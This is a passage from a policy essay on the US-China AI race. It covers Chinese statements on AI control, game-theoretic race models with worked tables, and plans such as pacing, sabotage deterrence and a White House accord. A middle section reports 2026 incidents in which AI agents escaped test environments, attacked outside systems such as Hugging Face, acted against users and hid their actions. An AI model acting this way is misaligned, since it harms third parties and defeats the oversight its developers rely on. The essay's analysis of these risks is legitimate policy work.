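Beijing's request in return is a little more informative. Xi's line about not guarding against each other was a polite complaint about export controls, and it could be read as a condition for cooperation. If so, he did not insist on it, since China agreed to the incident channel without getting the restricted AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described disputes over AI chips that the meeting had left open, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce*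 (CNA, 2026) noted that new American chip curbs were testing the truce by November 20.

### What China has acknowledged

Chinese officials had been talking about human control of AI long before Amodei's essay. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already contained the phrase that Xi repeated in Shenzhen in November 2026, that AI should always remain under human control. Because it is a stock phrase, his use of it is not evidence that American warnings had changed anyone's mind.

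Other documents are more specific. In November 2023 China joined the United States and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because of problems controlling them. In September 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It describes a risk that AI systems might one day acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, gave loss of control more attention.

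The framework describes the danger more bluntly than anything Trump has endorsed. It is nonbinding guidance from a standards committee, not a statement by Xi. Even so, Sacks would probably dismiss an American official who published the same description as a doomer.

In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, reads the article as a claim that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. That worry is related to, but distinct from, the worry that humans will lose control of AI. The Party wants to control what AI systems tell people and who uses them, so an AI that perfectly obeyed a dissident would alarm Chen even though a human controlled it. When Chinese officials say "controllable", they may mean that the Party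 can control AI or that humans can.

None of these acknowledgments has visibly slowed Chinese laboratories. Z.ai and Moonshot kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, fifteen days before the Shenzhen meeting. China has strict AI rules, and Hyams lists several: protections for children, limits on deepfakes, and a court ruling against replacing workers with AI. These rules can delay a product, but they address harms other than catastrophe, and none limits how capable a model may become.

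China is therefore a counterexample to the idea that acknowledging danger leads to restraint. Sacks plausibly answers that the Party can admit a danger and then decide by itself what follows, while an American admission prompts journalists, voters, state legislators and lawyers to react. On that view, the same admission hurts America more than China. However, American restraint in 2026 mostly followed security incidents, not admissions of danger.

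### Does Beijing mean it?

Skeptics think China talks about safety to gain standing while it catches up. The timing fits their view, since China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a July conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries and presents China as a leader in open-source AI. Speeches about human control require no concessions from China and make it look like the responsible power, particularly next to a US president who calls the danger a hoax.

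The skeptics' best evidence is that Chinese companies release their models' weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is good at cyberattacks, and the developers cannot recall the weights if something goes wrong. Beijing has the power to stop these releases, and a government deeply afraid of losing control of AI would presumably think harder about allowing them.

The Chinese warnings may still be sincere. Officials wrote some of them mainly for a domestic audience. The standards committee's framework advises Chinese developers and regulators, so a government seeking approval abroad would have little reason to put its most alarming sentence there. The Party, which fears most things it cannot control, also has selfish reasons to fear AI that it cannot control. Even if Beijing wants prestige, it could be publicizing a concern it really has, as governments often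 do.

China's failure to slow down is also weak evidence that Beijing does not believe in the danger. A country that is behind gains little safety by stopping alone, since the leader will build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic made much the same argument in June about one laboratory pausing while its competitors carried on. Bessent talks about runaway agents and still insists on winning, so continuing to build does not show that a government dismisses the danger.

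Hyams goes further and argues that China would probably slow down if America did. But his reason is that Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, which could be true even if nobody in Beijing worried about AI at all. (Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails.)

Beijing most likely takes the risk somewhat seriously, deeply distrusts American motives, and sees no reason to slow down first. The view that the warnings are a sign of weakness seems to play a small part in its thinking.

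### What exploitation would look like

Some kinds of evidence would quickly change that judgment. The clearest would be Chinese internal documents, leaked or obtained by American intelligence, in which officials cite American fears as a reason to spend more, build faster or take a risk they had been avoiding.

Bargaining would leave more public evidence. If Chinese negotiators began to offer incident reports or safety talks only in exchange for advanced chips, and demanded more each time an American executive or official sounded frightened, they would be using the admission of risk as leverage. Complaints about export controls alone would not show this, because Beijing was already making them before the September warnings.

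The incident channel offers another test. Suppose American officials report their laboratories' failures, as an honest reading of the agreement requires, and China reports nothing for a year while its companies release increasingly capable agents. Either Chinese laboratories have been remarkably lucky, or Beijing is collecting information without sharing its own.

Faster Chinese progress after an American warning would not be strong evidence that the warning caused it. A model released a few weeks after a warning, as Kimi K3 was after the June order, must have been in development well before it. An investigator would have to show that China sped up beyond its earlier trend and that new chips or a new copying method did not explain the difference. The evidence would be stronger if a large American laboratory stopped training for several months and Beijing responded by moving scarce chips into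 one national project to overtake it. Even then, Beijing would be exploiting the pause, and the investigator would still have to show that acknowledging the risk had mattered too.

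## Whether the risk of losing control outweighs the risk of losing the race

Even if Beijing exploited an American pause, the United States might still be right to pause. Step 5 of the argument is that losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint removes. The usual objection is that winning the race is worth little to a country that cannot control the AI it has built.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that many people who want to race hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist. It argues that a country has this advantage only while somebody in it controls the leading AI systems, and that the rapid self-improvement that could create such a lead would also make it easier to lose control. The paper concludes that the expected benefits of racing are modestly lower than they look.

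Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would overpower the armies of great powers. A system that could defeat China's military could also defeat America's if humans lost control of it. It would also have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or sabotage slow progress, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. They add that China might attack American data centers before the project was finished, and that whoever commanded a superintelligence could escape democratic checks at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

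This argument works only against people who hold the assumption. Bessent seems to hold it, since he said nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Sacks describes several companies with roughly equal models, which doesn't require the assumption, but in that world falling a few months behind China would also matter less.

### Racing to the precipice

A race can lead even careful people to take dangerous risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's s. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing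 a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it has a 1/n chance of being the winner anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

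s = µ / (en), or complete safety if µ is at least en

In this model, the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety. The chance rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, increases.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, so a team that drops every precaution makes up for a capability gap of half the full range.

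| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If every team's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information usually makes things worse. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to complete safety. A leader that sees a rival close behind therefore takes fewer precautions. (There are exceptions. At low enmity and low µ, public information can be safer than private, and adding teams sometimes reduces the danger when each knows only its own strength.)

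The information in question is about who is ahead. Every team in the model already knows how dangerous the technology is and races anyway. If the result applies to real laboratories, it is an argument against publishing rankings of their AI systems, not against warning about loss of control.

The model also leaves out any way for teams to pause, monitor each other or make a deal, and they choose their safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues do, however, recommend building trust and merging projects.

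### A worked example

A small calculation shows what the American choice depends on. Let q be the chance that the United States gets to a decisive AI system first. Let p_US and p_CN be the chances that an American or a Chinese winner loses control of it. A controlled American win is worth 1 to Americans and loss of control is worth 0, whoever causes it. A controlled Chinese win is worth c, which plays the same part as 1 − e in the 2013 model. The expected value is then:

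V = q(1 − p_US) + (1 − q)(1 − p_CN)c

Suppose that racing gives the United States an 80% chance of winning, and that restraint lowers this to 70% but halves the risk that the United States loses control of its AI.

| Assumptions | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| p_US falls from 20% to 10%, p_CN = 20%, c = 0.3 | 0.688 | 0.702 |
| p_US falls from 2% to 1%, p_CN = 2%, c = 0.3 | 0.843 | 0.781 |
| p_US falls from 20% to 10%, p_CN = 20%, c = 0 | 0.640 | 0.630 |

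These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Restraint is slightly better than racing when the danger of losing control is serious, but racing becomes slightly better if Americans would consider a Chinese victory with AI under control as bad as losing control altogether. When the danger is small, racing is much better.

Katzke and Futerman concede the same thing with a simpler example. A country might estimate a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction, it will build its own superintelligence.

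The first row of the table depends heavily on the assumption that restraint halves the risk. If restraint costs ten points of q, it has to bring a 20% risk below 12% to be worthwhile. A pause during which nobody learns how to control AI would not be worthwhile, however large the danger was.

The formula also shows how much of its chance of winning, q, the United States could give up for greater safety without being worse off. This example assumes that q starts at 80%, c is 0.3 and both countries face the same risk at first. Halving the American risk would then justify losing about 12 percentage points of q if that risk starts at 20%, about 6 points at 10%, 3 points at 5% and only 1 point at 2%. How much a delay lowers q depends on the size of the lead, but a few days should lower it much less than several months.

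The formula doesn't include acknowledgment. An official's announcement that p_US is 20% doesn't lower q unless it leads to restraint. Acknowledgment might also raise V. If candor about failures lowered the American risk from 20% to 18% without any delay, V would be 0.704, slightly higher than with the restraint in the first row.

### From rivalry to mutual assurance

The calculation treats China's behavior as fixed, but each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the think tank RAND, shows how the size of the danger can change the kind of contest the two countries are in.

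In their model, two countries each choose a careful or a fast path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a fast one has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either country takes the fast path, both lose k because catastrophe becomes more likely.

A country that speeds up while its rival stays careful therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses k. If the gain exceeds k, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by going fast whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If k is larger, mutual care is also stable, because neither country gains by speeding up alone.

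Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, which makes the gain from speeding up alone 1.6. The United States would then face these payoffs:

| What the countries do | US payoff if k = 1 | US payoff if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| US fast, China careful | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both fast | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| US careful, China fast | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When k is 1, the best outcome for the United States is to race while China holds back. When k is 2, its best outcome is for both to hold back, even though the prize is the same size. In both columns, it should still race if China does. Belief in the danger can make two sides that each wanted to win willing to stop if the other does, but it does not end the race by itself.

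Both countries have to believe in the danger, though. If Americans think k is 2 and the Chinese think it is 1, China will go fast whatever the United States does, so the United States should go fast too. An American warning that persuades only Americans, perhaps because Beijing dismisses it as a trick, therefore doesn't change the race. Abraham and colleagues say that the countries also need common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each knows the other sees it, and some way to verify that the other is being careful.

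Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence already puts countries in this position, which they call a trust dilemma. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10. If both holding back were worth only 2.5, the country would need to see more than a two-in-three chance.

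Verification matters because it limits what a country can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of a kept agreement at 1 and notes that a country that breaks it has only slightly better than an even chance of winning if its rival finds out quickly. If winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0, an even chance of winning is worth at most 1, so cheating gains nothing even if there is no risk of catastrophe. If slow detection raises the cheating country's chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement unless the risk of catastrophe is at least 37.5%.

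### When the leader stops alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the two countries to be unequal. Each can pause or race toward superintelligence, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-take-all race can settle on a mutual pause if they consider loss of control at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They would have to consider it almost nine times as bad before either would pause while the other raced. Both thresholds are much lower if the countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

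When one country is well ahead, the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Sacks and Johnson fear this outcome, and the paper describes safety there as a "handicap". In one such case, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. It pauses anyway because it prefers a 62% chance of a safe win to an 88% chance of a dangerous one. So restraint can be the better choice for the United States even when it helps China.

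The paper offers weaker support for its conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. It relies on public letters, polls and summits, many of them from 2023 and 2024, to show that governments increasingly fear losing control. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a call to prohibit superintelligence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) concludes more mildly that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

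### Does a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger may make no difference once a race is under way. Suppose China will deploy a system tomorrow if the United States does not deploy one today, and either system has a 20% chance of ruining everyone. Waiting does not reduce the chance of ruin, so an American president can ignore it, whether ruin means a recession or extinction, and consider only who gets the prize. Tan calls this situation a "suicide region", in which rational rivals deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good. Small disasters would not stop them either, because the winner would still take everything.

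*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that rivals may also neglect safety because strategic defeat seems immediate, while misalignment seems like a problem for later.

Tan's cancellation holds only if the risk is the same whether or not a country waits, and if second place is worth almost nothing. It fails if waiting makes the American system safer, as restraint does in the worked example, or makes China more likely to wait. Second place has been worth a good deal so far, since Chinese laboratories have stayed a few months behind and still found plenty of customers. Tan could answer that superintelligence will be different. If so, the cancellation will hold when the danger is greatest. Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters and having the winner share the prize, which would be like raising c.

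Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful, though it also assumes that the race has begun. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, with the leader moving a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pausing until either safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. Both are stable in a middle range, and if the risk is high, pacing is stable but racing is not.

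The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and they slow down because a disaster would end their income. A pacing agreement would therefore not require altruism from either side. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but the firms can get stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

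Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the 2013 model about information. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, knowing that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut corners, because nobody can respond afterward. Real laboratories watch each other and adjust constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for a long race, though the 2013 result may apply to a final sprint.

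### What race advocates reply

One reply is that China will build the same system anyway, and less carefully. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar point after the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

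Chinese carelessness strengthens the case for racing, but in the first row of the worked example, racing is better than restraint only when p_CN is above about 67%. Below that, the United States gains more by making its own likely win safer than by making a Chinese win less likely. American speed may be one reason for Chinese carelessness, so an American slowdown could also lower p_CN by allowing Chinese laboratories to take more care.

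Another reply is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. The 2013 model supports this, since a leader with no close rival can take more precautions. Trump said something similar in Ireland when he claimed that winning would help with the risks, and Amodei's plan for using the time is another version of this reply. But a country that builds a nine-month lead and never slows down has the same p_US as a country with no lead, unless it does more safety work along the way. Anyone who makes this reply has therefore accepted that the United States should slow down at some point, and is arguing about when.

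There is a good case for waiting, because researchers may learn more from a month of safety work on a nearly dangerous system than from a month spent now on a weaker one. But it is hard to tell when a system is nearly dangerous, particularly if AI is improving itself by then. A government that has spent years denying the danger may also be slow to recognize it.

The simplest reply is that the danger of losing control is small or speculative. If it is 2%, racing is clearly the better choice in the worked example, and no argument about the value of controlled victories changes that. Whether this reply succeeds depends on evidence about the AI systems.

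### What AI systems did in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose software was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

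OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that this was the most severe case it had found. The change matters for estimates of p_US because engineers can fix a faulty barrier, but if models regularly try to get around barriers, every future barrier has to hold against a more capable model.

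On July 30 Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic had told at least one of them that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Meta's models were also involved in a security incident that summer.

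On September 9, Anthropic announced a fourth case that its first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, so the low rate of four in 481 million offers limited reassurance. The missed case also shows that a company can overlook such behavior even when looking for it.

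In May, METR, an independent organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

None of these cases was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the systems. In several of Anthropic's cases, safeguards had been switched off so that testers could measure what the models could do. The incidents are strong evidence that current models sometimes misbehave in serious ways, but much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to stop a future model.

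Experts disagree about that step. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told Booth that if developers cannot contain a model at this level, they should worry about much more powerful ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, put more weight on poor engineering. She said the test environment was never truly sealed off and that systems in nuclear plants must meet a far higher standard. If Khlaaf is right, better engineering could lower the risk a lot with only a modest delay. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, also wants stronger containment but thinks the country should prepare in case even the best practices are not enough.

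In July several experts told Booth that they could not tell how severe the incident was, because OpenAI had not said how long the agents ran or what instructions they had received. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack. California and New York require companies to report a critical incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside an outside investigation by METR.

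Survey estimates of the larger risk are not very solid. Roussel and colleagues cite median estimates of about 5% for human extinction. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more. From these and an older survey, Roussel and colleagues settled on 15% for a catastrophe of any kind, including a permanent loss of human control. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past cases, and people who choose to study AI may be unusually excited or worried about it.

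Still, these figures are well above 2%. In the worked example, halving a 5% risk is worth giving up about three percentage points of America's chance of winning, and halving a 15% risk is worth giving up about nine. Anthropic's six-week delay probably set research back by a few days, and a loss that small should reduce America's chance by less than three points. A stop long enough to use up most of the American lead could easily reduce it by more than nine, unless China stopped too.

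## Strategies that acknowledge the risk and still compete

A long pause in American AI development is hard to justify while China keeps going, and a pause of a few days removes little risk. Some people who fear both loss of control of AI and a Chinese victory therefore propose lengthening the American lead, so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. Others propose persuading China to slow down too, or choosing precautions that take hardly any time.

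### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published the best-known plan on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

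His first step is to place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each frontier company with employee-level access. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The later steps depend on this one because a company has little reason to slow down in return for a rival's promise that nobody can check.

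In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and would need a way to verify compliance. The United States would keep its chip controls in the meantime.

Amodei wants any slowdown in AI development to be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, so that the United States stays ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He argues that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then either run the risks that American companies had been trying to avoid, or keep control of their AI and use it to dominate democracies militarily.

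Amodei wants a year or two, but estimates of the US lead range from three to nine months. Under his own rule, the United States can't take that much time unless its lead grows or China slows down.

### Where chip controls come in

Export controls are in the plan to close that gap. A small calculation shows how. Let L be the American lead in months. Let r be the speed of American progress during a slowdown and c the speed of Chinese progress, both as fractions of the normal American speed. The lead then lasts for

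T = L / (c − r) months

and over that period American AI arrives (1 − r) × T months later than it otherwise would. That delay is the extra time for safety work. The table assumes that American laboratories go at half speed.

| Lead at the start | Extra time if China goes at full speed | Extra time if China goes at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
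| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |

When China goes at full speed, the extra time always equals the lead, which is Amodei's rule. Slowing China by a quarter, to take an illustrative figure, would double the extra time and make a year possible. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, China's pace would also fall without further intervention during an American slowdown, though Amodei wants to stop the copying as well.

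Anthropic made the same case for controls in a paper on where American and Chinese AI could stand in 2028. It called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and wrote that the main task for the United States was "to avoid squandering our advantage". In July 2026 the company asked for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

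Timing is the weak point. Amodei expected his measures against China to widen the American lead over three to five years, but he feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Chinese laboratories already have the chips they will use this winter, so new controls would not slow them much by then. During the period that frightens him most, the United States would have to rely on its current lead and controls.

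### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation with five principles, which Parekh has summarized. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, because a model can escape or be stolen before it is released. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangerous skills in biology and hacking and for signs that people could lose control of the model. They could block a training run as well as a release. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement. A speed limit would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A qualified agency would hold back any model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

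Parekh thinks the testing and threshold rules together come close to a license to train. They require much more than the state laws do and could cause real delays.

The amount of time depends on the last principle. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A threshold lets a company move on as soon as its safeguards are good enough, while a cap delays careful and careless companies equally. Thresholds are better for the American lead if safeguards come quickly. If nobody can work out how to build good enough safeguards, a threshold could stop American laboratories indefinitely, which a cap would not do.

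Amodei responds to the objection that China would not obey an American law by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and lists the three bills on chip controls that Amodei wants Congress to pass: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh points out that they gave the government no role and proposed no waiting period or enforcement. A competitor could therefore ignore the limits without penalty.

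Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's principles have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". They may do better in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but Trump would have to sign it.

### Building the brakes first

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The letter now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

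The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the world has no means of doing it together. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and working out how to verify a training limit doesn't delay any training, so this proposal protects the US lead better than any of the others. But it does nothing about the risk until governments agree to use the verification tools.

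John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. RAND's model of an AI race gives this reasoning some support, because the two countries in the model can both settle on caution only if each knows that the other sees the danger. But the signatories work for American companies and Google's laboratory, so their letter cannot show what anyone in Beijing believes.

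### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, relies less on trust. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI. The paper argues that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they may die along with it if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, hack the training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data center.

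Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think it already roughly describes the great powers' situation, and they want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and building data centers away from cities. The United States and China each hold back from a sprint out of self-interest, because the other would sabotage the effort.

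Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear weapons material, and laboratories would guard their model weights. The third is competitiveness. The United States would make more of its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's, bring AI into its armed forces, and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

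So the country keeps competing in everything except the final sprint. Amodei sees a wide lead as giving time for safety work, but in this strategy a wide lead can provoke an attack. The strategy also depends on China noticing an American sprint in time to stop it. A large data center is easy to see from space, but a better training method running in an ordinary data center is harder to detect, and if AI improves itself quickly, China may have only weeks to act. A government that doubts it will get enough warning may attack early, perhaps against a project that posed no threat.

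### The White House accord

The Trump administration has its own mix of these strategies, though it hasn't called it a strategy for managing catastrophe. On September 29, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

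1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
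4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. The text allows for later laws but creates no legal duty now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

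None of these terms acknowledges that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the first layer covers loss of control without using the phrase. Companies need to monitor alignment only because their models might not do what they intended. That summer, several companies' models had broken into systems their developers never meant them to enter, and so had escaped their control to some degree. The accord also has no terms on the pace of development, so a company can keep all four promises and train as fast as it likes.

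The administration got the companies to promise outside audits without alarming anybody, and the audits should take little time, so one could count this as a success for its approach. But the promises came after months of disclosures and warnings by the companies themselves, and it is hard to imagine Trump hosting the ceremony if they had said nothing. Leaving the danger unnamed also has a drawback. An auditor checking for "unintended" hacking knows what to look for, but the four layers don't specify when a model would be too dangerous to keep training.

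### Does caution make a competitor stronger?

All these plans assume that the United States can take safety precautions and still compete. Amodei goes further and argues that responsible companies attract talent and sometimes customers, which leads the rest of the industry to follow their example. He calls this a "race to the top". If caution makes a company or country more competitive, safety and keeping the lead conflict less than they seem to. Supporters point to four gains, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

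Avoiding costly failures is the best supported. Basu relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's two halts in training then lasted 25 days in all. Suppose that heeding the warnings would have taken five days of research time. Five days is a fifth of the 25 that OpenAI lost, so the extra care would have paid for itself if it had even a one-in-five chance of preventing both stops. (This counts a day of stopped training as a full day of lost research, which is too generous to caution, but it leaves out the frozen jobs and the permanent cost of monitoring.)

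But the warnings OpenAI ignored were internal, and a company can listen to its own staff without telling the public that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic told the public more than anyone else, and its models still broke into other people's systems. There is good evidence that listening to specific warnings saves time, but much weaker evidence that public acknowledgment does. The main benefit of public acknowledgment here is probably that other laboratories can look for the same fault. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

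Better protection against theft would directly help the United States keep its lead, because China could otherwise steal a finished model instead of building one. Anthropic gave security as one reason for its pretraining delay, and Amodei's September plan included stronger security at the laboratories. But nobody has shown that laboratories that talk about catastrophe lose fewer secrets, and a company that cared only about profit would also protect its model weights. Embedded evaluators could make theft easier, since each one is another person with an employee's access whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. The companies would have to vet them as carefully as their own staff.

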